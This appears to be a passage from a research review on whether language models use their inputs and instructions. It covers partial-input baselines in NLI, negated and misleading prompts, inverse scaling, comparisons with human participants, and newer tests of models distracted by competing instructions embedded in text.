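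SNLI failed the check and is not one of the ten. Only 70% of its random pairs were neutral, because so many captions describe a man, a woman or some children. One random pair combined a caption about a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with one about a person carrying a big bag over tough terrain. SNLI's convention is to assume that both sentences describe the same person if that is reasonably possible, so the correct label is contradiction. A model that answered "contradiction" before and after such a swap could be right both times.

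Attentiveness varied greatly between datasets. Twelve fine-tuned models gave these results, apart from a few that had not learned a task well enough to score:

| Dataset | Task | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI, two labels | 97.0–100% |
| WANLI | NLI, three labels | 97.8–99.8% |
| MNLI | NLI, three labels | 46.9–81.8% |
| QQP | Paraphrases of questions | 97.1–99.9% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases of sentences | 78.7–100% |
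| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 97.6–99.5% |

The lowest attentiveness on MNLI came from a small T5 model that answered only 60.9% of ordinary items correctly. The other models scored at least 83.5% on ordinary items, but their attentiveness was still only 64.3% to 81.8%. They often labelled a hypothesis true or false based on an unrelated premise.

MNLI also has strong clues in its hypotheses. Hypothesis-only models reached 61.7% on it, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. On RTE and WANLI, the best such models beat the most common label by only 10.5 and 7.4 points. This suggests that models learn to rely on the hypothesis when it is informative, but QQP doesn't fit the pattern. A model that sees only one of QQP's two questions can score 78.8%, about 16 points above the most common answer, yet models that see both questions almost always detect when one of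 them changes.

Elazar and colleagues give reading comprehension as their main example of strong clues that models don't rely on. Their question-only models scored up to 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, while full-input models were highly attentive. But the question-only models also received a passage from elsewhere in the dataset, with the right answer inserted at a random place. Spotting a phrase that doesn't belong may be easier than finding the answer in a real passage, where the same type of model scored 89.6%. The 98.5% may therefore be weak evidence of clues in the questions, and QQP is the better example.

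### How far the two studies disagree

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested one type of model on two closely related datasets and found that it used the context. Elazar and colleagues present their results as qualifying this conclusion. In their larger study, use of the context depended on the dataset and the model.

The two studies had similar results but drew different conclusions. In the 2022 experiment, RoBERTa-base averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items. In the later study, the same type of model had an attentiveness of 73.4% on MNLI. Srikanth and Rudinger took their 73% as evidence that models use the premise, while Elazar and colleagues considered their figure low. Both readings are fair, since a model can use the premise on most items and fail to use it properly on the rest.

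The two percentages measure slightly different things. On an edited item, the model must give the new correct label, while attentiveness counts any change of answer, even from entailment to contradiction. Srikanth and Rudinger also chose items on which shortcuts work, and their edited premises stayed on the same topic. A random premise usually changes the topic, which should be easier to notice. As Elazar and colleagues point out, a model could therefore pass the random test by checking only whether the two sentences share any words.

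Random replacement tests whether a model notices that the premise and hypothesis are unrelated. To test whether the model understands how they are related, an edit must keep them related. COPA has a similar limitation, since finding the related event is often enough to answer correctly.

Ignatev and colleagues provide a replacement test for SNLI that avoids the problem of accidental contradictions. They changed every premise to "Something is happening." and counted how often a fine-tuned RoBERTa still gave the original label. On 276 "easy" items, whose hypotheses contain known clues, its score fell from 98.9% to 51.4%. On 285 "hard" items without those clues, it fell from 83.1% to 28.1%, which is below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The retained share on the easy items was 28%, so RoBERTa relied on the premise for most of its success even where the hypothesis could have helped. (The same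 odd sentence in every item may also have had an effect of its own.)

### Prompted models and remembered facts

Elazar and colleagues also tested GPT-3, in the version called text-davinci-003, by prompting it with instructions and solved examples. They gave it up to three sets of examples from MNLI, each with one item per label:

| Solved examples | Accuracy | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7% | 92.9% |
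| 3 | 74.9% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 77.4% | 62.0% |

Adding nine examples to the prompt made GPT-3 more accurate but less attentive, and measuring accuracy alone would have missed the drop in attentiveness. On RTE, however, attentiveness stayed at 99.5% or above regardless of the number of examples.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have seen MNLI in its training data and memorized the labels. Memorization could explain low attentiveness, but it's less clear why three examples would lower it so sharply. The examples may instead have changed how readily GPT-3 answered "neutral". If it rarely used the other labels at first, the test would have covered only the clearest cases of entailment and contradiction, and a random premise would easily have changed those answers. The share of neutral answers at each step would help decide between these explanations.

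In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models can use memory in place of the premise without having memorized any labels. They changed the relation stated in the premise but kept the names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that Bush is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.

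Models were about twice as likely to wrongly predict that the new premise entailed the hypothesis if they classified the hypothesis as true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for text-davinci-003 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). McKenna and colleagues inspected the altered items and found that 9.6% were still entailments by accident, so some of the supposed errors were correct answers. This shortcut relies on the model's own knowledge of the world, so a hypothesis-only model trained on the dataset could easily fail to reveal it.

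### Training on replaced premises

Elazar and colleagues also used random pairs for training, since a program can produce any number of them. For every MNLI training item labelled entailment or contradiction, they added a copy with a random premise and the label "neutral". A word such as "sleeping" then becomes a less reliable sign of contradiction, because each hypothesis containing it also appears with the neutral label.

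The attentiveness of T5-large rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%. As with Han and Wang's training penalty, a large change in how the model used its input barely affected ordinary accuracy. However, the new training items were of the same kind as the test items, so T5-large may have learned to read premises more carefully, or just to answer "neutral" when the sentences have nothing in common. Testing it on Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items would be a good way to find out. If it just learned when to answer "neutral", some of the low attentiveness on MNLI came from models that had never seen unrelated pairs and hadn't learned how to label them.

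For GPT-3, Elazar and colleagues put the replaced items in the prompt. Attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7% (the starting figure differs slightly from the one in the table), but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. The additional neutral labels don't explain the loss, because accuracy was 78.1% and attentiveness 69.3% when the prompt contained extra neutral examples with their real premises.

### When a partial-input baseline fails

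A dataset can have shortcuts even if its partial-input score is low. Feng and colleagues gave an artificial example with code words and also looked for such shortcuts in the real SNLI data.

They trained BERT on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% for the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. With the extra word, the model therefore got right 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. Researchers would normally have classed these items as hard.

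One of these items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends with the word "camera". Given only the hypothesis, the model answered "entailment". When "camera" was added, it correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training items were captions about children smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this a shortcut because "camera" seems useless to a human reader. But people do tend to smile for cameras, so the word is arguably weak evidence. The model still got the answer from input that didn't mention the boy smiling, and it needed both the hypothesis and "camera" to do so.

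This matters for researchers who use partial-input models to filter out easy items. SWAG, a multiple-choice commonsense benchmark, uses answers selected because they fooled a group of partial-input models and other simple classifiers. BERT then solved the benchmark easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering may produce datasets just difficult enough to defeat the filters, while stronger models can still find shortcuts by combining parts of the input.

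## Asking for the wrong answer: negated instructions

Flipping a COPA question or swapping an NLI premise can leave it unclear which answer is right. Asking for the *wrong* alternative avoids this problem. In an item with two alternatives, the right answer is then always the alternative that was wrong before.

Jang, Ye and Seo (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, did this with 300 items from each of nine datasets, including COPA. (They first released the work in 2022.) Their negated prompts reverse the instruction, so that a request for an "appropriate ending", for example, becomes a request for an "inappropriate ending". For COPA's item about the ladder, a pair of this kind could read:

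| | Original prompt | Negated prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Complete the sentence with an appropriate ending. | Complete the sentence with an inappropriate ending. |
| Sentence | The man lost his balance on the ladder, so | The man lost his balance on the ladder, so |
| Right answer | he fell off the ladder. | he climbed up the ladder. |

A model can answer both prompts correctly without using "so", the word that marks the question type here. It only has to find the event related to the loss of balance and, if the prompt asks for an inappropriate ending, choose the other one. Negated prompts therefore test whether a model uses the instruction, but not whether it distinguishes causes from effects.

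### Why larger models did worse

As with the two questions in BCOPA-CE, a model whose choice doesn't depend on the instruction gets exactly one of the two prompts right. If A is its accuracy on the original prompts and N its accuracy on the negated ones, then

A + N = 100%, and so (A + N)/2 = 50%.

This also holds for items with more than two options, as long as any wrong option counts as correct under the negated prompt.

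If a model ignores negation, its score on negated prompts falls as its accuracy on ordinary prompts rises. A model that picks the right ending 60% of the time scores 40% when asked for the wrong one, and a model that picks it 90% of the time scores 10%.

Jang and colleagues found that larger OPT and GPT-3 models, across a range of 125 million to 175 billion parameters, did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones. The average of the two stayed near 50%. The decline on negated prompts as models grow became known as inverse scaling.

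The name can mislead, because the larger models were not necessarily worse at using the instruction. A small model that picks answers at random scores 50% on both kinds of prompt. It beats a large model on negated prompts only because it can't identify the right ending. The average of the two scores is a better measure of whether a model uses the instruction, and it hardly changed with model size.

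Three remedies helped little. Larger versions of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions, also did worse on negated prompts than smaller ones, and the same was true of models given solved examples. Fine-tuning on negated prompts improved scores on those prompts but lowered them on the original ones, as would happen if a model learned to prefer the less plausible ending whatever the prompt asked for.

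For comparison, Jang and colleagues gave the items to three 13-year-olds and reported a gap of 31.3 points in the average over both kinds of prompt. Three children are enough to show that the negated prompts make sense to a human reader, but too few to estimate the gap reliably.

### Ranking answers by likelihood

The models in this experiment did not write their answers. The team's published code, *negated prompts for llms*, scores the answer options instead. In the basic form of this method, the program computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt,

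log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(wordₖ | prompt, word₁ … wordₖ₋₁),

and counts the most probable option as the model's choice.

This puts the negated instruction at a disadvantage. Text rarely describes a man climbing a ladder just after he has lost his balance on it, and the word "inappropriate" has to outweigh that low probability. Suppose a model assigns the fall 20 times the probability of the climb under the original prompt, and twice the probability under the negated one. The instruction has cut the ratio by a factor of ten, but the model still chooses the fall, so the experiment records no effect.

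In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in six open models. Their prompts were unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", each with one right and one wrong next word to compare. The models gave the right word the higher probability in 92% to 97% of the positive sentences, but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Yet in 95% to 98% of the pairs, the negation moved the ratio between the two words' probabilities in the right direction.

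By itself, this shift is weak evidence that the models understood the negation, since any extra word that made a model less certain would also bring the two probabilities closer together. A second experiment is more convincing. Zhou and colleagues switched off attention, the mechanism that carries information from one word to another, in the later layers of each model. Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and the other five models improved too. The later layers had evidently been pushing the models back towards the familiar word. (The gains may be slightly overstated, because they come from the best cut-off layer for each model on the same sentences.)

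The scoring method therefore probably hid some of the instruction's effect in the 2022 experiment. But it can't fully explain the result, because other researchers found similar failures without ranking whole endings.

In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) had models write their answers to two-choice questions about science and everyday life. Each prompt included ten solved examples to show what the instruction meant. All seven models still did worse when asked for the incorrect option than when asked for the correct one, and those with 7 or 13 billion parameters often scored below 50%.

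The larger models did follow the instruction most of the time. Balepur and colleagues also counted how often a model's two answers were consistent, with one option chosen as correct and the other as incorrect. A model that ignored the instruction would never give consistent answers. GPT-3.5 gave them on 72% to 87% of the items, depending on the dataset, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. When it answered the same request twice, its answers matched at least 97% of the time, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency.

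### From inverse scaling to a U-shaped curve

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) explained how performance on negated questions could first worsen and then improve as models got larger. They built NeQA, a set of two-choice questions in which a word such as "not" or an added "choose the wrong answer" reverses the right choice. They treated each question as two tasks, answering the original question and noticing the negation. Accuracy at answering the original question rose steadily with model size, while accuracy at noticing the negation stayed low until the models reached a certain size, then rose steeply.

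A simple formula shows how the two combine. Let q be the share of original questions that a model answers correctly, and n the share of negated questions on which it reverses its answer. If reversing is equally likely for right and wrong answers, the accuracy on negated questions is

N = q·n + (1 − q)·(1 − n).

When q rises by one point, N changes by 2n − 1 points. Knowing more therefore lowers the score if the model reverses its answer less than half the time, and raises it if the model does so more than half the time. If a small model has q = 60% and n = 10%, it scores 42%. A medium-sized model with 80% and 20% scores 32%, and a large one with 95% and 90% scores 86%. These scores form a U when plotted against model size.

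The results on NeQA depended on the prompt as well as the model. With a plain prompt, three of four model families showed inverse scaling, meaning that larger models did worse, but all four improved with size when the prompt included solved examples with reasoning. The program compared only the probabilities of the letters A and B, so the inverse scaling could not have come from one answer's text being a more natural continuation. However, the choice of questions favoured inverse scaling. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 questions from groups whose original versions, without the negation, larger models answered better, so models that ignored negation were bound to get worse with size.

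*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) also found that the decline could reverse, reporting a U-shape in six of eleven tasks on which larger models had been doing worse. NeQA was one of the six, but *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that Google's larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones on it.

Instruction tuning also appeared to help more in some later tests than in those of Jang and colleagues. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) compared GPT-3 with a later InstructGPT on SNLI items with "not" added. GPT-3's accuracy was 26.7% and InstructGPT's was 64.0%. But InstructGPT gave slightly more wrong answers than GPT-3 when completing sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of".

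### Current models asked for a wrong option

The closest recent counterpart to the 2022 experiment had the opposite result. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, with reasoning turned off. They asked for the correct option in multiple-choice questions and then for an incorrect one. In a separate task, they asked whether a text was positive or negative and then for the opposite label.

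The table shows results, in per cent, for school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes). The success rates for the negated request are calculated from the published shares of answers that were still correct.

| Parameters | Science: correct option | Science: incorrect option | Average | Reviews: true label | Reviews: opposite label | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
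| 0.8 billion | 65.0 | 43.7 | 54.3 | 82.5 | 16.7 | 49.6 |
| 2 billion | 80.3 | 23.4 | 51.8 | 84.6 | 24.7 | 54.6 |
| 4 billion | 91.7 | 65.4 | 78.5 | 89.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| 9 billion | 94.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 90.4 | 51.3 | 70.9 |
| 27 billion | 97.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.0 |

On the science questions, accuracy on the negated request follows the full U-shaped curve within one model family. From the smallest model to the next, accuracy rises on the original request and falls by about 20 points on the negated one, while the average of the two stays near 50%, as in 2022. The three larger models do better on both requests. Models of moderate size can now give a wrong answer when asked, even without written reasoning.

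A model can also satisfy the negated request because it doesn't know the right answer. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore take the questions a model got right under the normal instruction and report how often it still gives the correct answer under the negated one. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) separates the two causes of a wrong answer in the same way, and uses the term "negation blindness" for models that know the answer but miss the reversal. On the multiple-choice sets, this failure rate fell from 71–96% for the smallest Qwen model to 0.5–4% for the largest.

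With four options, a model that responded to the negated request by choosing at random would still pick the correct one, and so fail, 25% of the time. The nine-billion-parameter model, in the middle of the range, failed on 16% to 25% of these questions. Unlike the largest model's rates, these rates alone don't show that the model was avoiding the correct option rather than choosing at random.

Wording also mattered most for mid-sized models. Each figure is an average over three versions of the instruction. On a set of financial news sentences, the nine-billion-parameter model had a mean failure rate of 57% with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have obeyed some versions almost always and others almost never. Small grammatical choices can change how a negated question reads. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares "incorrect"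 with "not correct" and notes that a question beginning "Is it not" can sound like an invitation to say yes.

### Getting only some answers wrong

A harder version of the request asks a model to control how many answers it gets wrong. In Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues' *Inverse IFEval* (2025), one group of prompts contains a list of easy questions and tells the model to answer, for example, exactly five of ten correctly. Another language model grades the responses. These are some of the scores out of 100:

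| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9 | 93.2 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 75.3 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 58.4 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 21.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6 | 13.6 |

Reasoning appears to help a lot, perhaps because the model can write down the right answers, count them and change some. But the two Qwen models also differ in other ways, and GPT-OSS-120B did badly even though it reasons before it answers. Qwen's reasoning model scored 36 points higher in Chinese than in English on translations of the same prompts, so its ability to follow the instruction varied widely between languages. A low score doesn't mean that a model ignored the instruction, because a model that got six answers right instead of five would have noticed it but miscounted.

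### Negated questions without options

Models still often fail when the negation is part of an open question. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models did better here too, with the rate falling from 61% for the smallest of three Gemma models to 37% for the largest.

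People rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake and name the capital. An instruction to choose an incorrect option is harder to misread this way. Yoon and colleagues found signs of another cause inside the open models. In Gemma 3 12B, negation weakened the parts that retrieve the original answer, but less so when the model went on to repeat that answer. The models also repeated answers more often when they were more confident in them. Knowledge can thus still make the instruction harder to follow, as it did in 2022, although it no longer makes the larger models worse overall.

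The trade-off in fine-tuning can be avoided. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to move away from its original answer when a question was negated, and to move further the more confident it had been. They also penalized it for changing its answers to ordinary questions. On five datasets not used in training, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 37%.

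Standard fine-tuning also raised the first figure, to 87%, with little loss on ordinary questions, but it taught the model to rely on a few stock alternatives. For example, a model that always answers "Paris" when asked for an incorrect capital follows the instruction for Spain but not for France. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, the model changed its answer less often after standard fine-tuning (19%, down from 34%) and more often after the confidence-based training (40%).

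## Irrelevant and misleading instructions: models compared with people

A negated prompt asks for a different answer to a familiar question. An instruction can also have nothing to do with the task, or name another task altogether. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested both kinds on NLI. They wrote more than 30 templates, which are fixed texts with gaps for the premise and the hypothesis. Their main dataset, RTE, has only two labels, so the model had to answer "yes" if the premise entailed the hypothesis and "no" if it didn't. The templates fall into five groups:

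| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | PREMISE Are we justified in saying that "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Moderately misleading | PREMISE Can that be paraphrased as: "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Extremely misleading | PREMISE Is the sentiment positive? HYPOTHESIS |
| Irrelevant | PREMISE Single-family zoning is bad for American cities. "HYPOTHESIS"? |
| Empty | PREMISE HYPOTHESIS |

A model that follows a misleading template should score badly on natural language inference (NLI), because it would be doing a different task. For example, Webson and Pavlick checked 30 of the training pairs and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase, so a model that looked for paraphrases would miss nearly all the entailments.

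The models received up to 256 labelled examples in the same template. Most were fine-tuned on these examples, but GPT-3 only had 16 of them in its prompt. The models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. ALBERT did significantly worse with moderately misleading templates and the three-billion-parameter T0 with extremely misleading ones, but GPT-3 did about as well with either kind as with instructive templates. Only the empty templates were much worse for nearly every model.

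These results are weaker evidence about how models use instructions than they seem, because a template is the same for every item. A model can learn the task from the labelled examples, regardless of the template's wording. COPA's question type, however, changes from item to item, so a model can't infer it from the labels of other items.

The results without examples are therefore more informative. In that setting, most models did little better than guessing, except the T0 models, which had been trained on written instructions for many tasks but not for NLI. The strongest of them, T0++, scored 78% both with the template "Are we justified in saying" and with one that asked whether the hypothesis was grammatically correct. All the sentences are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English, T0++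 scored 72%, a retained share of 79%. On average, though, it did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other group of templates, so the instruction had some effect.

Changing the answer words mattered more than changing the template. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower if it had to output "no" for entailment and "yes" otherwise. Models often learned much faster from an unsuitable template with ordinary yes/no answers than from a suitable one with "cat" and "dog". They were evidently sensitive to the meaning of some words in the prompt, even when the instruction made little difference.

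### What people did with the same prompts

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do much worse with irrelevant or misleading instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers combined 22 of the earlier prompts, lightly edited, with easy sentence pairs to make 194 items. Each participant answered only one test item, since seeing several could have revealed what the researchers wanted. Each then answered four control items, which checked that people could do both NLI and the other tasks. The researchers excluded 93 of the 597 participants for finishing suspiciously fast.

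The sentence pairs for the misleading prompts were chosen so that NLI and the task named in the prompt had opposite answers. In one item, the premise explains that male rabbits are bucks and female rabbits are does, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is a buck. The prompt asks whether the two texts have many similar words. They do, so the answer is "yes". But the hypothesis is false, so the NLI answer is "no".

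The table shows how often people and models gave the NLI answer, in per cent, for one irrelevant prompt and one misleading prompt:

| Prompt | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: a remark about Middle English | 79 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 75 |
| Misleading: do the texts have the same meaning? | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 100 |

With irrelevant prompts, people still did NLI, much like the models, but their accuracy varied less across prompts. With misleading prompts, people usually did the task named in the prompt. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI anyway, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but varied a lot. On the question about meaning, it gave the NLI answer for all five items.

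People's low NLI scores with misleading prompts were not caused by an inability to do NLI. The results were very similar among the 384 participants who got both NLI control items right. Those who did best on the other control tasks followed the misleading prompts even more closely.

### Why a misleading instruction is the stronger test

Webson and Pavlick had argued that models which do well without a useful instruction probably don't understand instructions as people do. But people also did well without one, and the same experiment showed that they followed instructions when they had them. When the instruction is an irrelevant remark, readers have to guess the task. If they see two related sentences, the second in quotation marks and followed by a question mark, they can guess that they are being asked whether the second is true. High accuracy with an irrelevant prompt therefore shows that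 the task can be inferred from the input, but is little evidence of whether the model understands instructions. The COPA masking experiment leaves the same uncertainty because it has no human score for flipped questions.

A misleading prompt leaves less to guess, because it names a task that the reader can do. How much the score then reveals depends on how often the two tasks have the same answer. Suppose a model never makes mistakes at either task, does the named task on a share f of the items, and does NLI on the rest. If the two tasks have the same answer on a share m of the items, and the model is equally likely to do the named task on those items as on the others, its NLI accuracy is

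N = 1 − f · (1 − m).

If m is 90%, a model that always follows the prompt still scores 90% on NLI. Webson and colleagues chose items for which m is zero, so the NLI score is the share of items on which a model did NLI.

One weakness of the design for judging models is that, for most of the misleading prompts, all five items have the same pair of answers. For every item about grammar, for instance, the answer to the prompt is "yes" and the NLI answer is "no", while the items about having the same meaning are the other way round. A model that always answered "yes" would seem to follow the grammar prompt perfectly and ignore the same-meaning prompt. Such a bias could explain some of GPT-4's variation. Most of the control items for the named tasks have the opposite answers, so testing the models on those too would help show whether it does.

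NLI may also be an unusually natural task for people to guess. Webson and colleagues acknowledge that people might default less readily to other tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

In a small pilot study, students also answered 32 items in a row with the same prompt. One student, whose prompt asked about paraphrases but whose feedback was based on NLI, soon switched to NLI. Another had the same prompt without feedback and kept judging paraphrases. A third, whose prompt asked about grammar, noticed that nearly every sentence was grammatical and began to count unsupported statements as grammatical errors.

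People also reinterpret an instruction that doesn't fit the examples. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes similar behaviour in language models. In experiments by Camassa and Shiller (2026), repeated examples that contradicted an instruction could lead models to follow the examples instead. The fact that models learned NLI from labelled examples despite a misleading template is therefore weak evidence that they differ from people.

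### Which parts of a task definition matter

Other researchers kept the instruction relevant and removed parts of it. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, used a collection of 757 training tasks and 119 test tasks, each with a written definition. They sorted the text of the definitions into eight kinds of content:

- the main description of the input
- further details about the input
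- the action to perform
- mentions of the input within that action
- the main description of the output
- further details about the output
- the list of allowed labels
- the meaning of each label

They then deleted some kinds of content from all the definitions, retrained the models, and tested them on 76 training tasks they had set aside. Every prompt also contained two solved examples. These results are for their largest model, a T5 with three billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the output's wording matches the reference answer.

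| Definition | All tasks | Classification | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without further details | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Without any description of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without label information | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| No definition | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |
| Only basic facts about the task, with labels | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |

Removing the label information lowered performance about as much as removing the whole definition. The model then scored only slightly higher on classification than random guessing (53.4).

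This model lost almost six points on classification without descriptions of the input, so Yin and colleagues' conclusion that these descriptions are unnecessary seems too strong for it. Much of this loss doesn't show in the overall score because that also includes the generation tasks, where the model's score rose slightly.

The "basic facts" in the last row are the task's category, type of reasoning, subject area and labels. A category such as textual entailment largely specifies what the model should do, so this result shows that a short description can replace a long one, but not that the model can manage without information about the task.

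Yin and colleagues also shortened the definitions for models trained on the full versions. A program deleted phrases one at a time, as long as the score on 100 examples did not fall. For the largest T5, it kept only 41% of the text, and the score on new examples rose from 50.3 to 53.1. About half of the text describing the action remained, compared with 80% of the text explaining the labels. But a phrase can be unnecessary because the solved examples convey the same information, so deleting it without lowering the score doesn't prove that the model made no use of it.

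### Knowing the allowed answers and knowing the task

Yin and colleagues tested how much models rely on the list of allowed labels and on the labels' meanings in classification tasks, removing each separately. When the labels had already appeared in training, removing the list barely changed performance (a gain of 0.1 points), but removing the meanings lowered it by 13.2 points. When the labels were new, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points and removing the meanings lowered it by 6.1. The models therefore used information about the task, especially when familiar labels such as "yes" and "no" could mean different things in different tasks.

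Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, asked how much of the benefit of training on instructions comes from learning the allowed answers. They trained a T5 with 770 million parameters on the same collection of tasks, using original, simplified or empty definitions. A simplified definition contained only the possible labels for a classification task, and nothing for a generation task. Models trained with simplified definitions did almost as well as those trained with the originals.

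Before any such training, the model gave an allowed label on only 27% of the classification items and was right on 12.8%. After training on one item per task, it gave an allowed label 97% of the time and was right on about 43%, but choosing at random among the allowed labels scored 42.6%. With 200 training items per task, accuracy reached 52%. Random guessing would therefore achieve about three quarters of the gain from 12.8% to 52%.

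Answers in the wrong format can also make a model's score understate its ability. T0 scored 34.0% on these classification tasks, worse than random guessing, because more than a third of its answers were not among the allowed labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to those labels, it scored 51.3%.

Larger models learned more than the format. LLaMA-7B scored 59.2% on classification after training with the original definitions and 56.6% after training with the simplified ones, which don't describe the task. Random guessing would score 42.6%, so the model kept 84% of its gain over guessing when trained with the simplified definitions. It must have learned something about how to choose between labels even without a task description, though it could have inferred the task from the solved example in each prompt.

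Models trained on simplified definitions could not have ignored a complete instruction, because they never received one. The same is true of the COPA models that never received the question type. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to answer a wide range of requests, with complete and then with simplified definitions. Its classification score fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, but the first score was already close to random guessing, so it had little room to fall. Its score on generation tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8, so it did depend on the definitions for those tasks.

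A familiar answer format can also interfere with following a new instruction. *KCIF* (2024) reports that scores fell by about 20% on average when models had to give the text of the right option instead of its label, and that some models kept giving labels.

### Newer models and competing tasks

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 comparison with the models of 2026, but several newer experiments give a model an instruction that conflicts with the task its input suggests. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text that was itself a question or a request. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to proofread a request for a JavaScript function and wrote the function instead.

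The models followed the instruction for 73.8% of the mathematical problems, but for only 5.1% of the long passages that ended in a question. GPT-4o succeeded on 0% to 7% of these passages, depending on the instruction. When the models failed, they usually answered the question instead. More capable models weren't reliably better, since the older GPT-3.5 translated 41% of such passages correctly and GPT-4o only 7%. An explicit warning to treat any questions as part of the text raised Llama-3.1-70B's success rate to only 13%.

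The distance between the instruction and the question may be one reason. GPT-4o translated 31% of the passages correctly when they averaged 362 tokens (words or parts of words), but 2% when they averaged about 3,000.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses less obvious competing instructions. Each text contains three stray remarks, such as a leftover note asking for a different output format. A model passes only if it follows the user's instruction and ignores all three. The models tested included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of the leading models was fully reliable.

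Among Qwen3 models without written reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models look for hidden structure in the text and mistake the remarks for commands. A small model may pass because it doesn't recognize that the remarks could be commands. If so, its higher score doesn't show that it understands the user's instruction better. The higher scores that small models once had on negated prompts weren't a sign of better understanding either.

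A model can also choose the right task and then do it badly. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses prompts with two tasks, one of which has priority. Before special training, Qwen3.5-9B gave exactly the required response in 19.8% of cases and Gemma4-31B in 39.2%. But for eight of nine models, the most common failure was to pick the right task and get the answer wrong, so a low score on such a test is a poor measure of how often a model follows the wrong instruction.

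Scoring can also overstate how often models follow instructions. Besides their tests with incorrect options, Farajidizaji and Raina asked Qwen3.5 models to solve arithmetic problems and return twice the answer. They counted a failure only when the model gave the original answer, so any other wrong number passed. Even by this lenient measure, the 27-billion-parameter model failed on 17.7% of the problems it could normally solve in one set. The nine-billion-parameter model failed on 5.2%, so performance on this instruction did not consistently improve with model size.

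A model that follows one unusual instruction may not follow another. In *Inverse IFEval*, Claude 4 Opus with reasoning did very well at giving deliberately wrong answers, but it scored only 47.5 in English on prompts that prohibited common formatting, such as bullet points and paragraph breaks.

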